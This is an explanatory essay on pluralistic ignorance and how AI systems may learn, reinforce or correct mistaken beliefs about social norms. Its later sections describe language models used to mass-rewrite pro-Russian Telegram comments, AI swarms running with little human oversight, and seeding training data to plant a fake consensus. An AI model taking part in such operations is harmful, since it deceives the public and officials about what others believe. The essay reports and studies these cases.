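In a laboratory, researchers can approximate publishing a poll in one country and withholding it from an identical one, which would be hard to do with real countries. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 small societies, nearly all with 20 members.

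In each round, the computer paired the members at random and each chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the payoffs changed for one randomly chosen member after another so that green earned them more, until almost everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. But if paired members chose different colours, both paid a penalty. The penalty was larger for the one whose colour was less popular, so anyone who tried green early lost money.

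All members knew how quickly preferences would change, so they had little reason to misjudge what others wanted. The experiment therefore tested whether a bad norm can survive without pluralistic ignorance.

Andreoni and colleagues calculated the share of a society that must abandon blue before a given member will do so:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × *b*/*p*

*b* is what she gains by choosing the colour she prefers, *p* is the maximum penalty, and γ is how many rounds sooner she thinks the change would happen if she switched. A society tips when enough people have switched that even someone with a γ of 0 would follow.

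In the baseline condition, *b*/*p* was about 0.14, so this tipping point was 43 per cent, or about nine people out of 20. A member would go first only if she believed this would bring the change forward by about six rounds. In another condition, larger gains from change lowered the tipping point to 30 per cent, and a member had to expect to bring the change forward by only one and a half rounds. Based on the researchers' estimates of what people believed, about one person in 100 would go first in the baseline condition, compared with more than half in the other.

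The results matched this prediction closely. Each condition in the table had six societies.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from changing | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Information about what people preferred in other societies | 43% | 4 |
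| Faster news of what others were choosing | 43% | 1 |

The poll took place in round 14, when a clear majority was likely to prefer green. It changed nobody's payoffs and gave people little information they could not have worked out themselves, yet five of the six societies then changed. The most likely reason is that it showed everyone at once that others were ready to move. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary of the version published in 2021, reports ten successes in the 12 societies that had either a poll or information about preferences, while the earlier paper reports nine.

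Fewer members tried green when they learned of other people's choices faster, apparently because they quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue. When members set the penalty themselves, even people who would have gained from change raised it, seemingly to avoid the losses of a messy transition. People in real groups may punish rule-breakers for the same reason, without pretending to like the rule.

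In an experiment published in 2020, David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy left participants unsure what others wanted. According to Duffy and Lafky, participants chose between two "doors". Each earned a private amount that depended on the door, plus a social amount that rose with the number of others who chose the same one. Halfway through the experiment, the door that was better for most people changed, and nobody had told them it would. Groups were more likely to stick with the worse door when people were unsure of others' preferences and when the reward for matching others was large.

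Pluralistic ignorance thus appears to help bad norms survive, though they can also survive without it. Duffy and Lafky's own experiment gives less support to the claim that it helps. Groups changed later when it was harder to tell what the majority wanted, but mostly because preferences had changed later in those groups. Most groups eventually abandoned the old choice. The change began later but took less time when the reward for conforming was large than when it was small.

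In all these experiments, the researchers assigned people their preferences and paid them to conform. The participants were not giving up a custom they had grown up with, and nobody they knew would think less of them for not conforming.

### When the true figure does harm

Telling people the real average can backfire with those who were already doing better than it. In a study published in 2007, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their energy use compared with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to the low users' messages as a sign of approval, which suggests that it was not just unusually low readings returning to normal.

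*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model in which the same message can start rapid change, do little or cause a backlash. A backlash is more likely if the new behaviour is burdensome and people care mainly about themselves or resent doing more than others. A message can also push people away from the norm it describes. In *Uncovering Pluralistic Ignorance to Change Men's Communal Self-descriptions, Attitudes, and Behavioral Intentions*, men who read that other men held traditional views seemed to react by becoming less inclined to hide their own caring side.

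Sometimes there is no useful error to correct, as in the Bangladeshi villages where fewer than half the people approved of women working outside the home. People may also keep a custom while knowing that others would prefer something else. *A norm about harvest division* describes villagers who mostly offered the customary split of a harvest in a bargaining game, even when one player had done twice as much work as the other. Yet 51 of 72 correctly guessed that most of the village would think it best to divide the harvest by labour. The researchers concluded that people followed the custom out of respect for tradition, which a survey figure would not change.

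A correction can do the most harm when the opinion people are hiding is hostile to others. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin studied such a case around the 2016 American presidential election. They offered to donate money to an anti-immigration organisation on participants' behalf. Before the election, participants were less likely to accept if they thought someone might learn of their choice than if it was anonymous. This difference disappeared among participants who had read that Donald Trump was almost certain to win their state. After Trump won the election, it disappeared among the others too.

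In a second experiment, people punished someone less for a public xenophobic act if it took place where such views were popular. Together, the results suggest that news of Trump's popularity made people who already held these views more willing to act on them openly, and that they were right to expect less disapproval.

The same process helped women in Riyadh, because evidence that others agree makes people bolder whatever they believe. Such evidence can also mislead people, since many vote for a candidate for reasons unrelated to immigration. A xenophobic voter who treats every Trump supporter as an ally will overestimate how many people share his views.

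Anyone who plans to publish private opinions has to consider what those opinions are likely to be. If Katz and Allport were right that Syracuse students used public opinion as an excuse for their own prejudice, the most prejudiced students would have learned from the published results that many others shared their prejudice.

### Where correction has worked

Norm correction has worked best where fear of disapproval was stopping people from doing something they already wanted to do, and where the figure they were given described the people whose disapproval they feared. Both conditions held in Riyadh. Climate messages meet them poorly, because cost probably deters people more than their neighbours' disapproval does, and the figures describe whole countries.

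Telling people the real figure also seems to help more when they can act on it right away. The Riyadh husbands and the Saudi women looking for work both had a relevant decision to make within minutes of learning it, which is when Lee and Albarracín would expect a belief to matter most. Students who see the figure on a poster may have forgotten it by the time they go to a party a few days later.

When going first is too risky, people probably need to know that others have seen the figure too. The laboratory polls are the best evidence for this, though they involved only a few societies and small sums of money.

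These conditions come from comparing studies that differed in many ways, so each needs its own test. One possible setting is rural Uganda, where Perkins, Kakuhikire and colleagues interviewed 274 women with young children in eight villages for *Water Treatment Practices and Misperceived Social Norms among Women* (2024). Eighty-one per cent said they boiled their drinking water, but 49 per cent thought most women like them in their village did not. Those who thought so were about 20 per cent less likely to boil it themselves.

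The researchers suggest telling women that most of their neighbours boil their water. The true figure is encouraging and the reference group is small, but neighbours may seldom see each other boil water, so fear of disapproval probably isn't what stops the women who don't. If the message worked, it would show that correcting a mistaken belief can change behaviour without reducing that fear. If it failed, one explanation would be that women who don't boil their water assume others don't either, so that their behaviour shapes their belief rather than the other way round.

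## What an AI system learns when behaviour hides opinion

The researchers who measured perception gaps could ask people in confidence what they thought, but an AI system that has to fit in with a group can often observe only what people do, say or write in front of others. A *norm-learning system* uses such evidence to estimate what a group finds acceptable.

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that arranges meetings. The assistant has to work out whether people mind meeting at six in the evening. Its only evidence is the building's door records, which show that on an average evening 91 per cent of employees stay until seven.

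### From actions to preferences

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, under a scoring rule its designers supply. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's actions and looks for the rewards that would explain them. As *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out, a designer who only wants a machine to imitate people does not need to find the right rewards, as long as the ones found help the machine imitate them. The designer does need the right rewards if the machine is meant to serve people's preferences.

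To get from actions to rewards, the designer has to assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. In the standard version, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. For an employee who stays late on 91 evenings out of 100, this gives

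value of staying − value of leaving = ln(0.91 / 0.09) ≈ 2.3

Staying is therefore worth more to her than leaving, but we can't tell why from the calculation. She may enjoy the evenings, or she may dislike them, at −1, and stay to avoid disapproval, which she values at −3.3. She would behave the same way under either explanation while her colleagues are watching, so a machine that only imitated her would do equally well with either. But a machine that chose her hours would serve her badly if it relied on the first explanation and the second was true.

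In a related criticism, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models built on preferences have to treat following a norm either as rewarding in itself or as a means to some benefit. Neither description fits a person who simply asks what someone in her role ought to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the difficulty is general. They explain behaviour by what a person wants and a "planner", the way she turns wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, so even perfect knowledge of what someone does can't rule out any account of what she wants.

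Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because some of the simplest are absurd. She might want nothing at all, or she might want the opposite of what her actions suggest and always pick the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations like these are simpler than realistic ones, and that every realistic explanation has a counterpart, about as simple, in which the person's wants are reversed. Designers have to add an assumption about what people are like, and they can't get it from observation alone.

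People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often make the same ones. But in pluralistic ignorance, they share the mistaken assumption that other people's behaviour is sincere. An AI system built on that assumption will misjudge people's opinions in the same way.

### What 91 per cent compliance can mean

The assistant has to divide the people who stay late into those who like the custom and those who only go along with it. Let *s* be the share of employees who support the custom, *a* the share of evenings on which supporters stay, and *b* the share on which opponents stay. Then

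observed compliance = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

which rearranges to

*s* = (observed compliance − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose that supporters stay 95 per cent of the time and that opponents, under pressure from colleagues, stay 90 per cent of the time. If people stay 91 per cent of the time overall, support is (0.91 − 0.90) / (0.95 − 0.90), or 20 per cent. If the assistant's designers had assumed that opponents stay only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate from the same door records would be (0.91 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 95 per cent.

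| Assumed compliance of opponents | Inferred support | Effect of a one-point error in observed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 91% | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 73% | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 20% | 20 points |

The last column shows that heavy pressure makes support hard to estimate, because opponents behave almost exactly like supporters and the estimate depends on a very small difference. If a faulty door sensor recorded 92 per cent instead of 91, estimated support would double from 20 to 40 per cent.

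More records reduce random error, but slowly. With 1,000 independent observations, the margin of error is about 1.8 points for compliance and therefore about 35 points for support. Reducing the margin for support to 3 points would take roughly 140,000 observations, whereas asking 1,000 people a confidential question would bring it slightly below 3 points.

Collecting more door records cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often opponents of the custom stay. If they actually stay 89 per cent of the time, support is 33 per cent, but if they stay 91 per cent of the time, nobody supports the custom. In this office, an error of one percentage point in the assumed rate is enough to make the estimate of support wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far real behaviour can differ from the standard models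 of choice before conclusions about preferences go wrong.

### What robots would pick up

In 2023, the philosophers Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert raised this problem for social robots, such as robot receptionists, whose designers want them to follow the norms of the people around them. Much of the research on such robots treats a norm as a sign of what a community considers good. Coggins and Steinert objected that communities often maintain norms that most members privately dislike. A robot that learns by watching will learn those norms too, and its compliance may look like further evidence that the norms are popular.

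Asking people openly does not solve the problem. In one example, an organisation invites members of a community to choose a robot's norms, and 80 per cent endorse a particular norm, many of them only because they think everyone else likes it. The formula for the office also applies to what people say. If every supporter and 70 per cent of opponents endorse the norm, then 80 per cent endorsement means that only a third of the community actually supports it.

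Coggins and Steinert also doubted that robots could keep up with changing norms. Someone who breaks a norm may just be behaving badly, or may be among the first to abandon a norm that others will soon drop. Nobody can tell which until they see whether others follow. A robot that updates slowly will uphold norms that its users are abandoning, while one that updates quickly will copy behaviour that is merely rude.

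Their argument is conceptual, and they do not describe a robot that has made these mistakes. They suggest that designers use focus groups to ask people whether they endorse a norm or follow it because their peers expect them to. This is the right question, but a focus group is a poor place to ask it because those peers may be present.

### When observers allow for conformity

Designers could instead have the system assume that people conform. *Social norms as an interactive process* (Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt, 2024) simulated observers who make this assumption, and the results were worse than expected.

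They simulated 50 drinkers in five equal groups, from those who wanted very little to those who wanted a lot. Each drinker acted partly on her own desire and partly on her impression of the norm, with the norm getting 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the weight. Whoever saw her drink inferred which group she belonged to and adjusted their own impression of the norm. In some populations, everyone took each drink as a sincere sign of what the drinker wanted. In others, everyone allowed for conformity and assumed that other people conformed as much as they did.

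In both kinds of population, more conformity led to more mistakes about what others wanted. But at the two higher levels of conformity, observers who took it into account made more mistakes than those who ignored it, even though they were right that others were conforming.

To allow for conformity, an observer has to know what the other person thinks the norm is. The simulated drinkers could not see this, so each used her own impression of the norm instead, and small early errors grew. A drinker who happened to meet several heavy drinkers would come to expect heavy drinking, interpret later evidence using that expectation and become more certain. Eventually each drinker believed that nearly everyone belonged to one group, but they disagreed about which group.

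Observers who assumed that people drank as much as they wanted to misjudged many individuals but kept a roughly accurate picture of the whole population. This probably depends on the simulation starting with five groups of equal size and everyone believing that the groups were equal. Mistakes about individuals were then spread across all the groups and largely cancelled out. If everyone had started by believing that heavy drinking was the norm, conformists would have drunk heavily, and these observers would have concluded that they wanted to.

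The simulation is therefore not a good reason to ignore conformity, but it does show that a correction for conformity can backfire if it relies on the system's own guess about the norm. Chen and colleagues also held desires fixed and let everyone meet everyone, so their simulation left out changing attitudes and unrepresentative friends.

### What language models learn from text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn about norms mainly from text. They have no access to what people think but never write down, and those who write the most, like the Reddit users who post toxic comments, often differ from most people.

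Developers then usually ask human raters to compare a model's answers, and train the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer. A rater who privately finds a custom pointless may still mark down an answer that mocks it, because she is judging what is proper to say. If many raters do this, the training rewards agreement with the public norm.

Models do learn a great deal about norms this way. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various actions were in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings, and its predictions were closer to those averages than any participant's own ratings were. Three other models were more accurate than at least 98 per cent of the participants.

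The comparison was uneven because the models predicted an average while the people gave their own judgements. A participant who knew exactly what others thought, but disagreed with them, would have scored badly. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared standard than a personal preference. If so, the ratings are closer to beliefs about others than to private attitudes. If most people in an office wrongly think that their colleagues like staying late, they might rate leaving on time as inappropriate, and a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have learned their mistaken view of the office's standard.

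The models' errors also suggest that what people choose to write about affects what the models learn. All four overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the cinema. Strimling and colleagues suggest this may be because books and films focus on the romance and neglect the people sitting nearby.

Models do much worse at telling societies apart. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and for many situations they were poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. When the question named no society, three of the four gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

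### What people do and what they approve of

Few tests measure whether models can separate descriptive norms from injunctive ones. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had 871 American raters read about everyday misconduct and say what onlookers would do and what they should do. Six models then answered the same questions.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.69 at predicting whether family and close friends would punish the offender, but 0.62 at predicting whether they should. For co-workers and acquaintances, the scores were 0.56 and 0.46. Elsewhere, the paper gives higher averages for predicting what people would do, which would make the difference larger.

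The models also predicted more punishment than people did. When the onlookers were strangers, 60 per cent of the human answers predicted that they would do nothing. For onlookers who knew the offender slightly, some models predicted far more gossip than people did, and when asked what people *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation. Rai and colleagues suspect that outrage is over-represented in the training text and that later training rewards decisive verdicts, but they tested neither explanation. The human answers were also predictions, so they too may overstate how much punishment really occurs.

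*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models similarly mix the two kinds of norm, with their answers shifting from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. Some tests mix them too. The instructions in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) call a rule of thumb a "descriptive cultural norm" but then ask what portion of people agree with it, which is a question about approval.

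Models can also fail to distinguish what a group requires from what a few members happen to do. In an experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer model joined a group of models discussing exam questions. The others shared their reasoning with it only if it followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in its messages. Some members also had quirks that nobody enforced.

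The newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that took up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Most newcomers kept the quirks and got worse at both following the rule and answering the questions. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside for them. The rules were artificial, and each newcomer was a small model, although it had help from larger ones.

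Wynn and colleagues want models to pay closer attention to what a group punishes. This would help a model ignore quirks, but it would not reveal a norm that people privately reject. When people punish rule-breakers to look sincere, the punishment is real and only the motive is hidden.

Some models can distinguish people's private attitudes from their beliefs about others, even when given figures for the private attitudes. In the 125-country climate survey, people guessed how many others in their country were willing to contribute. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to estimate the average guess in each country. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 points on average. When it was also given the share who were actually willing, its error fell to 5.4 points. The same information made GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash less accurate, because they gave it too much weight.

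However, the instructions distinguished beliefs about willingness from willingness itself, and the models only had to reason from attitudes to beliefs. A norm-learning system that observes only conduct has to infer attitudes from it, without being told that conduct and attitudes may differ.

### Data that would separate attitude from compliance

The two explanations of the 91 per cent predict different results on an evening when nobody can see who leaves. Suppose that on such an evening supporters of the custom stay 95 per cent of the time and opponents 10 per cent. If 95 per cent of employees support the custom, about 91 per cent should still stay. If only 20 per cent support it, compliance should fall to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27, or 27 per cent. A few dozen observations from such evenings would be enough to distinguish the two explanations, which millions of ordinary door records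 can't do.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a general reason to vary the situation instead of collecting more of the same data. If someone always does what best serves her goals, an observer can remove much of the uncertainty about those goals by choosing the right environments. But people do not always act this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that varying the environment is then not enough on its own. The office calculation assumes that opponents do as they please when unwatched, while supporters behave as before.

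This assumption can fail in either direction. Employees who know the door keeps records may still feel watched, and the assistant then adds to the pressure it is trying to measure. When nobody is looking, people also break rules they believe in. Someone may sincerely support a ban on phones at the dinner table and still check their own when eating alone.

The assistant could therefore also ask. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it is much easier to tell a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning than to show it by making the coffee yourself for several days. To learn about a custom, the assistant would need to ask people confidentially whether it should continue and how many of their colleagues they think want it to. The table shows how the answers could distinguish three offices with identical door records.

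| Stay late | Privately support the custom | Average guess at support | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 95% | 90% | The custom is popular |
| 91% | 20% | 80% | Pluralistic ignorance |
| 91% | 20% | 20% | Something else keeps it going, such as fear of the boss |

The first question should ask whether the custom ought to continue, not whether people enjoy it. The answers must also be private, and employees must believe that they are. A list experiment can test whether people are still hiding their views.

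Anonymous choices with real consequences combine some of the strengths of both kinds of evidence. In a secret ballot on whether the building should close at six, voters don't have to fear their colleagues' disapproval, but a careless vote could change everyone's evenings.

Even a perfect measure of private attitudes would not settle what the assistant should do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that norms shape people's preferences, and that some of those norms are oppressive. An employee who has stayed late for 20 years may have come to prefer it. Whether her preference should count as much as a new colleague's is a moral question.

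### The case for trusting conduct

People's actions are sometimes a better guide to their values than what they say. In the survey about donating to WWF, far more people said they would give than actually gave. A system that learned from the answers alone would have greatly overestimated how much people were willing to give.

But the people deciding whether to donate were not trying to avoid a colleague's disapproval. Conduct is most informative when a person gives something up and other people's reactions do not affect the choice. Someone who stays late gives up time, but colleagues' reactions affect that choice.

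Seeing someone leave the office once is still better evidence of what she thinks than seeing her stay once. In the example with 20 per cent support, supporters are only about 6 per cent more likely than opponents to stay on a given evening, but opponents are twice as likely as supporters to leave.

A norm can also be useful even if few people like it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat norms as shared ways of solving coordination problems, so people who depart from them may lose out, at least for a time. Wynn and colleagues argue that even arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, help keep a whole system of norms stable. But they note that enforcement can sustain almost any rule, so the survival of a norm is weak evidence that it does any good.

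An assistant with information only about private attitudes could give bad advice. In the two-person office, Anna and Ben both want to go home, but whoever leaves alone loses 2. If the assistant arranged for Anna to leave at half past five because she wants to, and Ben stayed, she would be worse off than if she had stayed too. The assistant needs information about what Ben is likely to do to advise her about tonight, and about what both of them want to judge whether the custom is worth keeping.

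## How AI systems could reinforce or correct false beliefs about others

An AI system that mistakes compliance for approval can pass the mistake on to people. An office scheduling assistant, for example, might book more meetings at 6 p.m. because employees attend them. A new employee may then conclude that her colleagues like late meetings. A system with access to what her colleagues had said in confidence could instead tell her that most of them dislike late meetings.

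### How the feedback works

Suppose that only 20 per cent of employees support staying late, but people's conduct suggests that 70 per cent do. Of everything the new employee sees that bears on the question, 60 per cent is her colleagues' conduct and 40 per cent is AI output, such as meeting invitations, summaries and chatbot answers. If she gives it all equal weight, then

impression = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × support suggested by the AI output

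| What the AI output does | Support it suggests | Her impression |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the norm | 95% | 80% |
| Repeats what conduct suggests | 70% | 70% |
| Reports the truth | 20% | 50% |

A truthful system removes less than half of her error and leaves her unable to tell which side has the majority. Repetition doesn't change her estimate. It may make her more confident in it, but it shouldn't, because the system learned from the same conduct she can see for herself.

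Her estimate gets worse only if the system exaggerates, and a modest exaggeration can grow. Suppose that the system always reports 15 points more support than its data suggest. At first it learns from conduct alone and reports 85 per cent. If its designers then retrain it on a mixture of conduct and its own output, in the same proportions that the employee sees, the data suggest 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 85 = 76 per cent, and it reports 91. After more rounds it settles at

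70 + 15 / (1 − 0.4) = 95 per cent

and her impression settles at 80. The calculation assumes that her colleagues' conduct stays the same. If a stronger impression of support makes more of them stay late, the 70 will rise as well.

Language models sometimes make norms look stricter than they are. Americans surveyed by Strimling and colleagues rated the appropriateness of reading in church at an average of 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Errors this large were exceptions, and some made norms look looser instead. But different companies' models tended to make the same errors, so asking a second chatbot would be a weak check on the first.

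AI tools can also change what people appear to think by rewriting their posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates this on real social networks, using a language model whose edits made posts about abortion more favourable to abortion. The simulated population was opposed on average at the start and stayed so without the tool, but its average opinion became more favourable as more people used it. Such edits could create a perception gap even if nobody changed their mind, because the posts would be more favourable than the views of the people who posted them.

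### Whether people treat AI output as social evidence

The new employee may reasonably think that a chatbot's opinion is no evidence of what her colleagues think. Experiments on whether people conform to machines have had mixed results, and *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises several of them. One team repeated Solomon Asch's experiment on group pressure with robots as the group and found no significant conformity. Another team used a different version and found that people did conform. In a third study, children went along with the robots but adults tended to resist.

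People sometimes listen to an account even when they know it is a bot. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment on factual beliefs in which 70 per cent of participants who could follow an accurate bot did so at least once, although participants recognised that a bot was present.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people in groups where language-model agents made up between none and three-quarters of the members. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score.

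When a third of the members were AI agents, they contributed 61 per cent of the words in the group's final vocabulary. The group also agreed less on a description than an all-human group did. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the group, but people had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape. For example, groups led by people talked about a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares.

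The agents had this much influence partly because they ran on the same model. They started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so they looked like many individuals who happened to agree. People at first resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI, but accepted them as they came closer to the group's norm.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can shape a convention out of proportion to their numbers. It did not test whether they make people misjudge one another's attitudes, because nobody in the game had a private opinion to hide.

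### Groups made up only of language models

Yashwanth YS, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for pluralistic ignorance among language models in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (August 2026). The study used 100 scenarios, such as an order to return to the office or a neighbourhood plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each scenario, 20 agents discussed the policy. Sixteen were told that they privately objected to it, and the other four that they sincerely liked it.

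The agents first gave their views in private, then held a group discussion in two rounds, each with eight randomly chosen speakers. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of the opponents conformed in public. A dissenter then told the group about "serious concerns" and asked whether anyone else shared them. YS counted a cascade if open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o and in 0 to 26 per cent for the other seven models.

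YS also tried stronger messages on four of the models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each message set off a cascade.

| What the dissenter said | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have concerns | 14 | 48 | 9 | 0 |
| Several people have told me privately that they share my concerns | 10 | 64 | 47 | 0 |
| An anonymous poll found that 80 per cent of us are opposed | 8 | 25 | 36 | 0 |

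The poll, the closest of the three to a norm correction, did worse than a vague hint in three of the models. In the San Diego laboratory, by contrast, a poll usually led people to abandon the bad norm.

The models' conformity was also not entirely spontaneous. Opponents' instructions described the apparent support for the policy and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". When YS removed both instructions, 52 to 92 per cent of opponents still conformed, so the instructions do not fully explain the conformity. But the agents apparently still read about who had endorsed the policy, in scenarios designed to make dissent socially risky. And one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, conformed more without the two instructions (89 per cent) than with them (79 per cent), which suggests that the measure captured something other than pressure to fit in.

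The scoring is another problem, because a program counted supportive and critical words and treated neutral remarks as conformity. An agent that asked when the leaf-blower rule would start could count as hiding its objection. Human raters who checked GPT-4o mini's conversations found more conformity than the program did (70 per cent against 58), so errors in counting words probably did not inflate the result. But the raters also had to sort remarks into conforming or dissenting, with no neutral option.

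Some of the assigned objections were mild. Opponents of the leaf-blower rule privately found its goal understandable but its timetable too fast, so a polite remark about the goal could have been sincere.

The models seemed to misjudge the group. After the discussion, GPT-4o's agents guessed on average that 49 per cent of members privately opposed the policy, when 80 per cent did. The two figures reported for Kimi-K2.7 cannot both be right, because its agents' average guess could not have been 42 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of them guessed below 50.

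The models may also have recognised what the scenarios were about. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that an earlier finding of herd behaviour in language models was probably an artefact, partly because the set-up was so similar to classic experiments that models could identify its purpose. YS took the scenarios' subjects from well-known research on pluralistic ignorance, so the models may have been reproducing what that research describes.

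Even a flawless version of this experiment would not show how AI affects human norms, because no people took part. Each agent's private attitude was a line in its instructions, and the agent had no colleagues it would have to see again. Models are also unreliable substitutes for people whose opinions are changing. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave agents the profiles of 391 real participants and found that they struggled to predict each participant's views after reading comments on a topic such as universal basic income.

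The results matter most to people who use simulated groups to plan for real ones. An employer who simulated the office might conclude that nobody would follow the first person to leave on time. YS warns that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are. But human groups do not always follow a lone dissenter either, and none of the baseline societies in San Diego changed, so rare cascades are not clear evidence that the models behave differently from people.

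### Accounts that fake agreement

People can also use AI to deliberately mislead others about public opinion. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence campaigns, and the company OpenMinds identified 3,634 automated accounts that had posted pro-Russian comments on the messaging app Telegram between January 2024 and April 2025. According to DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), the accounts left about 316,000 comments in channels associated with Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Many of the comments praised Russian culture, public services and government.

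The accounts left isolated remarks that made support for the occupation look like the local consensus. They did not argue with anyone or provoke replies that might have weakened that impression. About a third of the comments were unique. The investigators inferred from odd word combinations and overly formal phrases that a language model had probably rewritten the same messages many times.

Such comments could distort a reader's impression more when they make up a larger share of what she reads. In the 110 channels where the investigation began, the accounts wrote about 97,000 of 2.9 million comments, or roughly one in 30. If 40 per cent of the other comments were pro-Russian, adding 97,000 more pro-Russian comments would raise the share to only 42 per cent. But under one post about drone attacks, five of the six comments came from these accounts. Someone who read only the comments under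 that post would have had a very different impression from someone who read the comments across the whole channel.

DFRLab could not easily find out what residents believed, so its investigation is evidence that someone tried to fake a consensus, but not that they succeeded. An earlier operation, run by people, seems to have had little effect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Russian accounts that targeted American Twitter users in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They did not study beliefs about other people's opinions, which a fake consensus should affect first.

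Schroeder and colleagues worry about a more capable kind of operation, the *swarm*, in which AI-controlled accounts keep lasting identities, coordinate with little human oversight and adapt to replies. These accounts could join many separate communities and make the same view seem popular in all of them. They could also fill the web with text meant for the programs that collect training data. Future language models would then learn the fake consensus and repeat it to people who had never seen the original posts.

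The researchers present these harms as possibilities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026, examines influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia and describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging. According to the paper, the most plausible near-term threat would combine AI's scale with people's knowledge of the local culture.

Fake agreement can also mislead officials. In June 2025, air-quality regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator's staff later contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the comments sent in their names.

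Five replies are far too few to show how many of the 20,000 were fake. The company that generated the emails sells AI tools but denies using them in this campaign. Whether or not AI wrote the comments, a regulator who took them at face value could have overestimated opposition to the rules.

A consensus fabricated with fake accounts can lead to pluralistic ignorance if real group members fall silent or start agreeing in public. It is not pluralistic ignorance at first, because the false evidence comes from outside the group. Once the members' own conduct supports the mistaken belief about what others think, that belief could survive even after a platform deletes the fake accounts.

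### Predicting where people are wrong

AI might help correct false beliefs by showing where they are likely to occur. Powdthavee and Geiger tested four language models for this in their January 2026 study of the 125-country climate survey. The best two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, predicted people's guesses about others' willingness to within about 5 points on average when they were also given the true figures.

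An error of 5 points is small enough to distinguish countries with very different gaps, such as Guinea and Thailand, but too large to rank countries with similar ones. Ordinary regression did about as well as the best model, though it needed survey results from most of the other countries.

All four models made less accurate predictions for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet. These include many of the places where surveys are hardest to run and a substitute would be most useful.

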